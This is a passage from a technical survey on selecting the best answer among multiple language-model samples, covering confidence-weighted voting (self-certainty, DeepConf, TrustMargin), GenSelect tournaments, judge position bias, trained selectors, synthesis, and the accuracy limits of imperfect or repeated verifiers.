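$$v(r) = (N - r + 1)^p$$

and add up the weights for each distinct answer. They call this Borda voting, after an election method based on ranks. Setting p to 0 gives a majority vote, and a very large p lets the top-ranked candidate decide alone.

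In the earlier example with samples 42, 42, 42, 36 and 36, suppose the three 42s have self-certainties of 16.4, 16.2 and 15.9, and the two 36s have 17.1 and 16.9.

| Rule | Total for 42 | Total for 36 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each (p = 0) | 3 | 2 | 42 |
| Sum of the raw scores | 48.5 | 34.0 | 42 |
| Ranks, p = 0.3 | 3.62 | 3.14 | 42 |
| Ranks, p = 1 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 36 |

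Adding up the raw scores is almost the same as counting votes, because the highest score is only 8% above the lowest. The scores in Kang and colleagues' worked example cover about the same range. Using ranks instead spreads the candidates out, and p determines by how much. Kang and colleagues suggest setting p to 0.3 for up to 16 candidates and 1.2 for 32 or more, and recommend tuning it on a few hundred questions. At 0.3, the winner here would still be 42. Across four benchmarks, the best setting averaged 56.51%, slightly above the 56.15% for a majority vote.

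### DeepConf

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, designed DeepConf for the very long solutions of reasoning models. Its confidence in a single token position uses only the k most likely tokens:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

Averaging C over the whole solution gives a simplified version of self-certainty, but this average can hide a local breakdown. If a solution of 20,000 tokens has a confidence of 17 throughout, except for a stretch of 2,000 tokens where it falls to 12, the average is still 16.5. DeepConf instead averages C over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and uses the lowest window average as the score, here about 12. Fu and colleagues observed such dips where a model repeatedly writes words like "wait" and "think again".

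The offline version first generates all the solutions, 512 per problem in the main experiments. It keeps the highest-scoring 10%, or 90% in a more cautious setting, and then takes a vote weighted by the scores. Fu and colleagues also tried two other scores, the mean confidence of the least confident 10% of windows and the average confidence over the last 2,048 tokens.

The online version saves tokens by abandoning weak solutions before they finish. It first generates 16 full solutions and sets a threshold from their scores. DeepConf-low sets it so that only the top 10% would pass, and DeepConf-high sets it so that the top 90% would. The system then stops any new solution as soon as a window's confidence falls below the threshold. It stops sampling once one answer holds 95% of the weighted vote, or after 512 attempts.

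DeepConf's best-known result is 99.9% accuracy on the 2025 AIME with the open model GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 97.0% for a majority vote over 512 solutions and 91.8% for a single attempt. The abstract also lists a token saving of 84.7%, but that comes from the online version, which reached 97.9%. The 99.9% comes from the offline version that scores the last 2,048 tokens, which saves no tokens. The test has 30 problems, so the offline gain over the vote is less than one problem. The same offline settings lowered accuracy on another competition, HMMT 2025, from 92.9% to 88.9%.

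Averages over 23 combinations of model and benchmark are more informative:

| Offline method, 512 solutions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 83.0% |
| Vote weighted by lowest window, nothing discarded | 83.0% |
| Top 10% by whole-solution average | 83.9% |
| Top 10% by lowest window | 84.4% |
| Top 10% by last 2,048 tokens | 84.5% |

The gain comes from discarding most of the solutions, and weighting alone adds nothing. About 60% of the lowest-window gain comes from one model, DeepSeek-8B, which improved by an average of 4 points over its five benchmarks. The two GPT-OSS models did slightly worse than with a majority vote. The sliding window didn't always help. On HMMT with DeepSeek-8B, the whole-solution average raised accuracy from 69.6% to 84.3%, while the lowest window raised it to only 79.0%. With GPT-OSS-120B, however, the whole-solution average reduced HMMT accuracy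 to 80.3%, while the lowest window reduced it by only about one point.

When run online, DeepConf-low used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a vote over 512 complete solutions in the 12 main comparisons, with accuracy changes between −0.9 and +7.8 points. Not all of that saving is due to confidence scores, because a plain majority vote could also stop once the answers agreed. For Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME, a full vote took 200 million tokens. Abandoning weak solutions reduced this to 140 million, and stopping once the answers agreed reduced it to 66 million.

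### Independent tests

Zhou and colleagues compared these methods on the same stored solutions from five open models, using GPQA Diamond and two years of AIME problems. Compute is given relative to a vote over 256 solutions.

| Method | Accuracy | Token cost |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 256 solutions | 78.71% | 100% |
| Majority vote, 32 solutions | 78.27% | 12.5% |
| Highest self-certainty | 73.85% | 100% |
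| Vote weighted by self-certainty rank | 79.63% | 100% |
| DeepConf offline, top 10% by weakest windows | 77.51% | 100% |
| DeepConf offline, top 10% by final tokens | 79.29% | 100% |
| DeepConf-low | 76.89% | 17.6% |
| DeepConf-high | 79.00% | 55.5% |

A plain vote over 32 solutions was more accurate than DeepConf-low and used less compute. It is easy to use much less compute than a vote over hundreds of solutions, because most of those votes don't change the answer. Zhou and colleagues did not test DeepSeek-8B, the source of most of DeepConf's original gain, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to.

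Token confidence is a limited guide to which answer is right because it mainly measures how hard the question is. Self-certainty had an AUROC of only 0.615 for separating right from wrong answers to the same question, and 0.529 for GPT-OSS-20B. When Zhou and colleagues used it to rank questions by how often the model got them right, it put 73% of pairs in the correct order. Information about difficulty also appears earlier in a solution. For a closely related score, the first 1,000 tokens already indicated how difficult the question was, but their AUROC for separating right from wrong answers to it was exactly 0.5, which is chance. The last 5% of each solution separated them best, with an AUROC of 0.651.

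Zhou and colleagues built a selector on this difference. It samples solutions until 32 have had a confident first 1,000 tokens or it has sampled 256 in total, so harder questions tend to get more attempts. It then weights each solution's vote by its rank on the final 500 tokens. The selector reached 79.54% accuracy with 17.6% of the tokens used by the full vote. It was 1.3 points more accurate than the plain vote over 32 solutions and used about 40% more tokens.

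Other tests mostly found small effects. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) applied DeepConf to agents that carry out tasks on websites. The best DeepConf variant succeeded on 43.8% of tasks in one benchmark, against 43.2% for a majority vote. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026), which proposes a rival method, had a more favourable result for DeepConf. Its reported margins imply that DeepConf's final-token version, keeping the top 10%, scored about 3.7 points higher than a majority vote.

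Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight model configurations and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes were both right or both wrong in 98.5% of cases, and the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of the rest. These results are little evidence about DeepConf's filtering, since Althoubi used only eight samples per question and discarded none. They agree with Fu and colleagues' finding that weighting without filtering adds nothing.

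### Fluent wrong answers

A model can also be confident for reasons unrelated to correctness. Zhou and colleagues found that digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation get higher confidence than ordinary words, and that the later pieces of a word get higher confidence than the first. Once a model has written the start of a long word, the rest is easy to predict. An answer's average confidence therefore depends partly on its mix of prose and formulas. Leaving out some of these tokens didn't reliably fix the problem.

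Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested whether confidence scores depend on the logic of a solution. They sampled ten solutions per question and recomputed the scores after breaking the links between steps, either by hiding earlier steps from the model when it scored a later one or by shuffling the steps. If high confidence meant that each step followed from the last, these changes should have made the selected answers much less accurate. Accuracy usually fell only a little, and sometimes it rose. The paper's text and table disagree about individual models, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Kim and Kim conclude that the scores mainly measure local fluency. However, a score that was barely better than random choice to begin with has little accuracy to lose, which is a weakness of the test.

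Confident errors can do the most harm when a selector discards candidates. If the most confident tenth of the solutions share a wrong answer, DeepConf discards the votes that could have outweighed it. In Fu and colleagues' 20 mathematics comparisons, ranking solutions by their least confident window and keeping only the top 10% raised accuracy in 12 and lowered it in 8, by up to 4.7 points. They attribute the losses to cases where the model was most confident in a wrong answer.

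Whether a higher confidence score predicts a correct answer or an error may even depend on the model. Althoubi fitted a selector that combined six signals, including the log-probability of the final answer. For Qwen3-8B, this signal got a positive weight when the model answered without a reasoning phase and a negative weight when it reasoned first. Althoubi interprets the negative weight to mean that higher confidence predicts error. But the weight was fitted alongside five other signals, so it doesn't show that log-probability would predict error if used alone.

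### Choosing between different models

Confidence scores from different models are not on the same scale. Zhou and colleagues had to set a separate confidence threshold for each model, and the thresholds ranged from 10.0 for GPT-OSS-20B to 19.0 for Qwen3-8B. A selector that compared raw scores would probably choose Qwen3-8B's answers most of the time, even though GPT-OSS-20B was more accurate (85% against 75% with majority voting).

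In *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems*, Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2025) score each response with a calibrated log-likelihood, which is meant to make scores from different models comparable. The method selects the response with the most confident score. It works on independent answers and on debates in which the models exchange answers. The researchers report improvements of about 4% on GSM8K, 3% on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU and 5% on the school science questions of ARC. They also report that the method beats majority voting among the models and repeated sampling from a single model with many more calls.

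Such a calibration may not hold for new models. When Althoubi fitted a selector on Gemma models and applied it to Olmo models, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a selector fitted on Olmo. The ranking of answers degraded much less than the calibration did.

### TrustMargin: memory or retrieved documents

A single model can also produce candidates that are hard to compare, such as one answer from memory and one written after reading retrieved documents. The documents can supply a missing fact, but they can also lead the model away from a correct answer. *TrustMargin* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) chooses between the two by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each answer under different prompts.

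Let D be the answer from memory and R the answer from documents. TrustMargin computes the average log-probability per token of both answers under three prompts: the question alone (ℓ_Q), the question with the documents (ℓ_QP), and the documents alone (ℓ_P). It then combines two margins:

$$M_{\text{prior}} = \ell_Q(R) - \ell_Q(D)$$

$$M_{\text{bind}} = [\ell_{QP}(R) - \ell_P(R)] - [\ell_{QP}(D) - \ell_P(D)]$$

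$$M = M_{\text{prior}} + 0.5\,M_{\text{bind}}$$

The first margin measures how plausible R is from memory, compared with D. The second compares how much the question raises each answer's likelihood when the documents are present. Subtracting ℓ_P keeps a name from being chosen merely because the documents mention it often. TrustMargin returns R if M is above −1.5 and D otherwise.

Suppose the question is where a film director was born, D is Paris and R is Lyon.

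| Prompt | Paris | Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Question and documents | −1.8 | −0.3 |
| Documents alone | −2.0 | −2.3 |

The prior margin is −2.0. The question adds 2.0 to Lyon's score and 0.2 to Paris's, so the binding margin is 1.8 and M is −2.0 + 0.9 = −1.1. TrustMargin returns Lyon. If Lyon had scored −0.5 on the documents alone, the question would have added only 0.2 to its score too. M would then be −2.0, and the answer would stay Paris.

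D is the answer the model chose when it saw only the question, so the prior margin is nearly always negative. The threshold therefore favours the retrieved answer more than a threshold of zero would, although Xu and colleagues describe it as conservative towards retrieval.

They tested the method on 2WikiMultihopQA and CWQA, two question sets that often require combining several facts. The table gives the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. Recovery here is measured against the better of the two fixed choices.

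| Model | Always memory | Always documents | TrustMargin | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.82 | 26.20 | 28.95 | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.55 | 27.73 | 35.51 | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.25 | 36.28 | 42.61 | 41% |

The gains are substantial for a method that generates no new text. The 8B model loses 3.6 points without the prior margin and 2.2 without the binding margin. Individual choices are still unreliable, because when the answer from memory was better, TrustMargin kept it only 60% to 66% of the time. All three models are small and the answers were at most 20 tokens long, so the results may not extend to larger models or longer answers.

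### When the probabilities are hidden

All these methods need token probabilities, but many commercial interfaces return only text. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* names this as a critical limitation of DeepConf. Partial access can be enough for DeepConf, since *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) computed its scores from only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Self-certainty in its original form needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary. TrustMargin needs the probability of a given answer under a prompt that did not produce it, and a list of the most likely tokens may not include that answer's tokens. With a text-only interface, a selector must use methods like BSDetector instead.

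## GenSelect: a reasoning model compares all the candidates

GenSelect puts several solutions to a problem into one prompt and asks a reasoning model to choose the best. It is a form of listwise judging in which the model writes a long chain of reasoning before choosing. The method needs only text, so it works with models whose providers hide token probabilities. Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues at NVIDIA developed it for competition mathematics (*GenSelect*, 2025).

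### Universal self-consistency

An earlier method, universal self-consistency, also shows a model all the candidates at once, but has it pick the response that agrees most with the others. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* to extend majority voting to answers that a program can't easily check for agreement, such as summaries or lists of names. They sampled eight responses, joined them into one prompt, and had the same model select the most consistent one, which it can do without knowing which response is correct.

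Universal self-consistency did about as well as majority voting where voting was possible. With PaLM 2-L, it got 90.2% on GSM8K, and a majority vote got 90.4%. On TruthfulQA, which has free-text answers, it raised the share of answers judged truthful from 62.1% for a single answer to 67.7%. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when the model was given 16 responses instead of eight. Chen and colleagues suspected that the model had trouble with the longer prompt and did not count reliably.

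A method that imitates a majority vote fails, like the vote itself, when many candidates share the same wrong answer. GenSelect instead has the model pick the best solution, so it can choose an answer that only one candidate gave.

### What the selector reads and writes

The selector reads summaries of the solutions. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, writes these summaries and keeps any backtracking and self-checking from the original solutions. In preliminary tests, Toshniwal and colleagues found no significant benefit from giving the selector the complete reasoning instead. Reasoning models already end with a short write-up of their solution, but using new summaries worked slightly better than using these write-ups.

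The prompt gives the problem and the numbered solutions, then tells the selector to work in three stages:

1. Group the solutions by final answer, explain the contradictions between the answers, and eliminate solutions with clear errors.
2. Check the remaining solutions for accuracy, logical order, completeness and the handling of special cases.
3. Compare the solutions that are still viable for efficiency, clarity, sophistication and robustness.

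The reply must end with the number of the best solution.

In the kennel example, the first stage would group four solutions under 147 and two under 56. The two groups differ in whether they count every dog or one of each breed, so the selector can check that step directly. A judge that sees only a solution with the answer 56 has to find the mistake without a comparison. Some of the criteria in the third stage have little to do with correctness, since a wrong solution can be clear and sophisticated. A later version of the prompt leaves those criteria out.

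### A tournament for 64 candidates

QwQ-32B, one of the two models tested, can handle 40,960 tokens across the prompt and its reply, which limits a prompt to about 16 candidate solutions. To choose among 64, GenSelect runs a knockout tournament. It splits the candidates into four groups of 16, picks a winner from each group, and then compares the four winners. This takes five comparisons in two rounds. A pairwise knockout would take 63 comparisons in six rounds, because each comparison eliminates one candidate and each round halves the field.

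Larger groups make each decision harder, but a correct solution has to be chosen fewer times. These effects roughly cancelled out, with accuracy of 72.1%, 72.6%, 72.3% and 72.1% for groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16, a difference of about one problem. Large groups are therefore the better choice here because they take far fewer calls. This may not be true for code, where Buvanesh and colleagues found that groups of eight led to more systematic ranking errors.

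### Results on 256 competition problems

The main test used 256 problems from AIME and HMMT competitions in 2024 and 2025. QwQ-32B generated 64 solutions for each problem and was also the selector.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 68.4% |
| Vote weighted by a trained reward model | 66.8% |
| QwQ-32B checks each solution separately | 69.1% |
| GenSelect, one tournament | 72.1% |
| GenSelect, vote over eight tournaments | 73.4% |
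| Oracle selector | 85.2% |

The reward model, a separately trained 72-billion-parameter model, scores each solution. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute its poor result to training on a different kind of data.

Eight tournaments raise accuracy from 68.4% with majority vote to 73.4%, which closes about 30% of the gap to the oracle's 85.2%. They solve 13 of the 43 additional problems that the oracle solves over majority vote. One tournament closes 22% of the gap. The same model scored three points higher when it compared solutions than when it checked them separately, so the gain comes from the comparison rather than from a stronger judge.

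QwQ-32B could also have worked out the answer itself while comparing the candidates, but that alone can't explain the result, because it was right only 60.0% of the time in a single attempt.

### When selection is a better use of compute than more samples

GenSelect uses compute that could have produced more candidates, so Toshniwal and colleagues compared a majority vote over 2N solutions with N solutions followed by N selections. The table shows accuracy on the same 256 problems.

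| Total calls | DeepSeek-R1, all solutions | DeepSeek-R1, half selections | QwQ-32B, all solutions | QwQ-32B, half selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.8% | 82.4% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 16 | 84.4% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 69.5% |
| 32 | 84.4% | 87.1% | 68.0% | 71.9% |

For QwQ-32B, selection did better than a majority vote with the same number of calls at every budget tested. For the stronger DeepSeek-R1-0528, selection solved one fewer problem than the vote at eight calls and about seven more at 32. A majority vote gains little from extra solutions at this point. QwQ-32B with four solutions and four selections did slightly better than a vote over 64 solutions (69.5% against 68.4%), with an eighth of the calls.

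These budgets count calls, not tokens, and leave out the calls that write the summaries. Selection also takes longer because it can't start until the solutions are finished.

### When a selector beats the vote

A strong selector can raise accuracy just by answering the question itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates this effect from the benefit of seeing the candidates, using multiple-choice questions about long videos. Qwen3.5-27B answered each question eight times. Other models then viewed frames from the video and picked an answer, both with and without seeing the candidates. On the Video-Holmes benchmark, a majority vote got 58.9% and the oracle 78.8%.

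| Selector | Answering alone | Choosing among eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-V | 32.5% | 51.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | 57.3% |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% |

The weakest selector gained the most from seeing the candidates, but its choices were still seven points worse than the vote. Only the two strongest selectors beat the vote, although GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the vote when it answered alone. These figures also credit selectors for correct answers that no candidate gave. Without that credit, the best margin over the vote on this benchmark is no longer statistically significant.

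A selector that beats the vote may still be less accurate than the same model answering alone. On the TempCompass benchmark, Muse Spark reached 87.2% as a selector, eight points above the vote, but scored about one point higher when it answered alone. On VRBench, where the vote was already right 91% of the time, both Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol were less accurate as selectors than the vote. Anyone considering a selector should therefore use questions with known answers to compare the accuracy of the vote, the model choosing among the candidates, and the model answering without them.

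### Position bias

The order in which a selector reads the candidates can affect its choice. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured this position bias in 21 models that compared pairs of chat replies. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first reply half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of choosing the first reply differed from one half by only 0.002, while Qwen 3 8B's differed by 0.192, which means it chose one position about 69% of the time. Among the eight models released in 2026, the difference ranged from 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.083 for GPT-5.4.

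Opposite biases on different questions can cancel out in an average, so Norman and colleagues also counted how often swapping the order changed the verdict. For the median judge, the verdict changed in 9% of chat comparisons and 17% of harder comparisons in areas such as mathematics and code. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on the harder set. All these figures come from models with reasoning switched off, so they are only a rough guide to a selector like GenSelect, which reasons at length.

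Which position a judge favours can depend on the prompt's layout. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, judges tended to choose the summary printed next to the original article, which was the first summary when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after them. A prompt that warns against favouring the first candidate could therefore fail to address this bias.

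Long lists make position bias worse. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models lists of 5 to 640 options with one correct answer. As the lists grew, accuracy fell and the models increasingly chose early options. Moving the correct answer further down the list made them less likely to find it. Adding thousands of tokens of irrelevant text did not cause the same decline, so prompt length alone doesn't explain it. With 160 options, choosing in stages from small groups, essentially a tournament, raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by about 20 points, and so did combining choices from several shuffled lists.

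### Why shuffling and voting help

Suppose a selector compares four candidates and only the second is correct. It identifies the correct one 40% of the time and otherwise picks whichever comes first. If the order stays the same, the wrong candidate in first place gets 60% of the votes, and repeating the selection only makes it more likely to win. If a program shuffles the candidates before each run, each comes first a quarter of the time. The correct candidate then gets 40% plus a quarter of the other 60%, or 55%, while each wrong candidate gets 15%. A vote over repeated selections will then usually return the correct candidate.

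Repeating a comparison without shuffling the candidates can make a biased selector look reliable. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias in Norman and colleagues' tests, but its test-retest reliability was 0.992 when it judged the same pairs again. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that has this weakness because it runs its judge three times with the candidates in the same order. The paper suggests shuffling them as an improvement.

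*ReThinker* (2026) uses a planned set of orders instead of random ones, so that each candidate appears equally often in every position. This may be unnecessary. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) studied a related bias, in which the order of the possible scores in a grading scheme affects the score a judge gives. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. For judges that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave about 85%. Agreement with human ratings improved mainly for judges with a strong bias.

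Small tests can easily exaggerate position bias. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that chose option D for 22 of 50 questions. Asking each question with its options in three different orders and taking a vote raised accuracy from 84% to 92%, which the paper presents as a correction of position bias. But the corrected system still chose D 20 times and made only four mistakes in total. D was therefore the correct answer to at least 16 questions, which explains much of the apparent preference for it.

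For their final results, Toshniwal and colleagues repeated GenSelect 32 times with the solutions in random order and took a vote. DeepSeek-R1 reached 87.1%, compared with 84.0% for a majority vote over its 64 solutions. QwQ-32B reached 73.0%, no better than with eight repetitions. The results don't show how much of the benefit comes from shuffling rather than repetition. Neither helps if a wrong solution is more convincing than the correct one regardless of their order.

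### Training a small selector

Small models are poor at GenSelect without special training. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to do it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

The training set was built from 37,000 mathematics problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved less than half the time. Each problem came with 2 to 16 of Qwen3-1.7B's solutions, of which at least one and no more than half were correct. The model being trained read the solutions, reasoned about them and gave the number of its choice, earning a reward if that solution was correct. Guessing at random would earn the reward at most half the time. A program had already checked every solution, so scoring a choice only required looking up the result. Since every set contained a correct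 solution, the model got no practice at recognising when all of them were wrong.

The table shows average accuracy on three competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025), with eight solutions per problem. The columns show which model wrote the solutions.

| Selection method | Solutions by Qwen3-1.7B | By Qwen3-4B | By Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 36.1% | 58.5% | 61.9% |
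| Majority vote | 47.0% | 67.5% | 70.2% |
| Untrained 1.7B selector | 37.9% | 60.4% | 66.0% |
| Untrained 8B selector | 53.3% | 69.7% | 73.5% |
| Trained 1.7B selector | 51.8% | 69.9% | 73.5% |
| Oracle selector | 61.1% | 76.7% | 77.8% |

Before training, the small selector was much worse than a majority vote. After training, it beat the vote in all three columns and did about as well as an untrained selector almost five times its size. It closed between 25% and 43% of the gap between the vote and the oracle, similar to GenSelect's 30% with QwQ-32B. The three competitions contain only 90 problems together, so a lead of three points over the vote is about three problems.

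The selector trained only on solutions from the 1.7B model, but it also helped choose among solutions from stronger models, so it evidently learned more than one model's typical mistakes. All the solutions came from the Qwen3 family, however, so the test doesn't show whether the skill extends to models with a different style or weaknesses.

Training worked less well for code. On programs by Qwen3-1.7B, a selector trained on code raised accuracy from 33.5% to 36.8%, while an untrained 8B selector reached 41.2%. The selector trained on mathematics reached 36.5% on these programs and did better than the code selector on programs by Qwen3-4B. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the code rewards were less reliable, because a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests.

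### Picking a candidate or writing a new answer

A selector's accuracy can't exceed coverage, however well it is trained. In the QwQ-32B experiment, 38 of the 256 problems had no correct solution among the 64 candidates, so no selector could have solved them. GenSelect also failed to choose a correct solution for about 30 problems that had one.

In other systems, nearly all the remaining failures are of the first kind. The system in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), which solves visual puzzles, already achieves about 95% of what its candidates allow, so a better selector could add very little.

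The alternative is synthesis, in which a model reads the candidates and writes a new answer. It can exceed the limit on selection by combining correct steps from several flawed solutions. But the model could also have solved the problem without using the candidates. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) tested this on 60 competition problems by having Qwen3-4B either read four candidates before answering or solve the problem again from scratch.

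| Correct candidates out of four | Synthesis | Fresh attempt | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When every candidate was wrong, synthesis was sometimes right, but a fresh attempt was right almost twice as often. Reading the wrong solutions evidently did more harm than good. After reading them, the model wrote about 1,700 tokens on average, compared with 8,300 for a fresh attempt, so it may have relied on the candidates instead of solving the problem itself. Solutions to other problems also lowered accuracy, so the harm doesn't come only from plausible wrong answers to the same question.

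Synthesis had its largest advantage over voting when exactly one candidate was correct. A selector that reads the solutions, as GenSelect does, can also choose an answer with only one vote, so this result doesn't clearly favor synthesis over GenSelect. Farmanfarmaian did not test such a selector. With two or more correct candidates, voting was more accurate than synthesis, though the difference was not statistically significant.

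*Compute as Teacher* (2025) reports better results for synthesis, which scored 0.85 against 0.81 for a majority vote over eight answers. But only about 1% of all questions had a correct synthesis and eight wrong answers. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from questions that a good selector could also have got right.

Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, combine the two approaches. Their system first picks a winner. If its checks suggest that the candidates are unreliable, it repairs the winner and the runner-up, writes a third solution with a new approach, and chooses among these three and the original winner. With Gemma 4 31B on 1,055 programming problems, the system solved 18 of the 117 problems where all five original programs were wrong. It also failed on 18 problems where at least one original program was correct, so its accuracy was 88.9%, equal to the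 original coverage. Selection alone, using a different selector, reached 87.6%. Writing new answers helped, but poor selection offset much of the potential gain.

Picking an answer also has practical advantages over writing a new one. A selector can be small, and training it requires no new correctness checks, whereas each newly written answer has to be checked. *TRACE* (2026) uses a compact trained selector to choose among the results of several search agents. It scored 1.2 to 1.6 points higher than the best method in which Qwen3-32B wrote a new answer.

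Synthesis is more useful when no candidate is clearly right or wrong. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared synthesis with picking a single candidate, using the same underlying system. Picking was competitive on search questions with definite answers, but synthesis was far better on open-ended research. Different reports may have the best evidence on different points, and a selector that returns only one report loses the others' strengths.

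## Checking each solution many times: repeated verification and DeepSeekMath-V2

A verifier accepts or rejects one candidate at a time. If it sometimes accepts wrong candidates, those errors limit the accuracy of any selector that relies on it, and drawing more candidates doesn't raise the limit. Checking each candidate many times can raise the limit, but usually by much less than a simple calculation suggests.

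### Why an imperfect verifier limits accuracy

Suppose a share p of the candidates for a question is correct. The verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. A share pt of all candidates is then correct and accepted, and a share (1−p)f is wrong and accepted. If the selector picks at random among the accepted candidates, its choice is correct with probability

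$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

Take p = 0.1, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05. The result is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045), or 67%. The number of candidates doesn't appear in the formula, so a selector with a million candidates would still be wrong a third of the time. More candidates only make it more likely that the verifier accepts something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact accuracy with N candidates, counting it as a failure if the verifier accepts none:

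$$\frac{pt}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = pt + (1-p)f$$

| Candidates | Coverage | Accuracy with one check | Accuracy with two independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 8 | 57% | 46% | 49% |
| 32 | 97% | 66% | 91% |
| 128 | 100% | 67% | 97% |

In the last column, a candidate must pass two checks whose errors are independent. This replaces t with 0.81 and f with 0.0025, so the limit becomes 0.081/(0.081 + 0.00225), or 97%. Before any check, the odds that a candidate is correct are 1 to 9. Each independent check it passes multiplies those odds by the t/f for a single check, which is 18 here, so they become 2 to 1 after one check and 36 to 1 after two.

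The limit is lower for harder questions, which are also the ones that need many candidates. If only one candidate in 100 is correct, the same verifier with one check reaches 15%. A stricter verifier accepts fewer wrong candidates, but it usually rejects more correct ones too. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that this trade-off determines how accurate verifier-based selection can be on a given question.

### Why repeated checks are not independent

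The 97% figure assumes that a wrong candidate that passed the first check still has only a 5% chance of passing the second. This is unlikely if the same model does both checks, because the wrong candidates that pass are the ones whose mistakes the model tends to overlook, and it will probably overlook them again.

In the extreme case, the verifier accepts the same 5% of wrong candidates on every check, so a second check doesn't remove any of them. If the second check also rejects 10% of the correct candidates that passed the first, it lowers the limit from 67% to 64%.

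Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works through a less extreme case. Half the candidates are correct, and the verifier accepts all the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The verifier's verdicts on the same wrong candidate have a correlation of 0.3.

| Checks a candidate must pass | Share correct if checks were independent | Share correct with correlated checks |
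|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times as many as independence would imply. Further checks still help in this example because every mistake has some chance of being caught. If the verifier always misses a share b of the wrong candidates, the accuracy of accepted answers can't exceed p/(p + (1−p)b), however many checks it runs. With p = 0.1 and b = 0.01, that limit is 92%.

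Some systems take a majority vote over the checks instead of requiring a candidate to pass all of them, and repetition can then make the results worse. Suppose p is again 0.1 and correct candidates pass 90% of their checks. A tenth of the wrong candidates each pass 70% of their checks, and the other wrong candidates fail every check. With one check, the limit is 59%. A majority vote over many checks accepts nearly all the correct candidates, but also nearly all the wrong ones that pass 70% of their checks, so the limit falls to 53%.

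Iyengar proves that this happens whenever voting multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Language models acting as judges met this condition on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but not on GPQA. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, so different models can also make the same mistakes. A simulation in *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) covers the range between these cases. Taking the majority of five checks raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on correct and on wrong candidates) by 11 points when errors were independent and lowered it by about one point when they were strongly aligned.

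### Accuracy levels off while coverage rises

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found such limits with real models in *Large Language Monkeys*. They had Llama 3 8B write 10,000 solutions to each of 128 problems from MATH. Going from 100 solutions to 10,000 raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tried choosing an answer by majority voting, by a reward model, and by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

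A majority vote will hardly ever return an answer that appears in only 1% of the samples, but the reward model could in principle have selected such an answer. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions with correct answers and found the reasoning sound in over 90% of them, so a better verifier would have had sound reasoning to detect.

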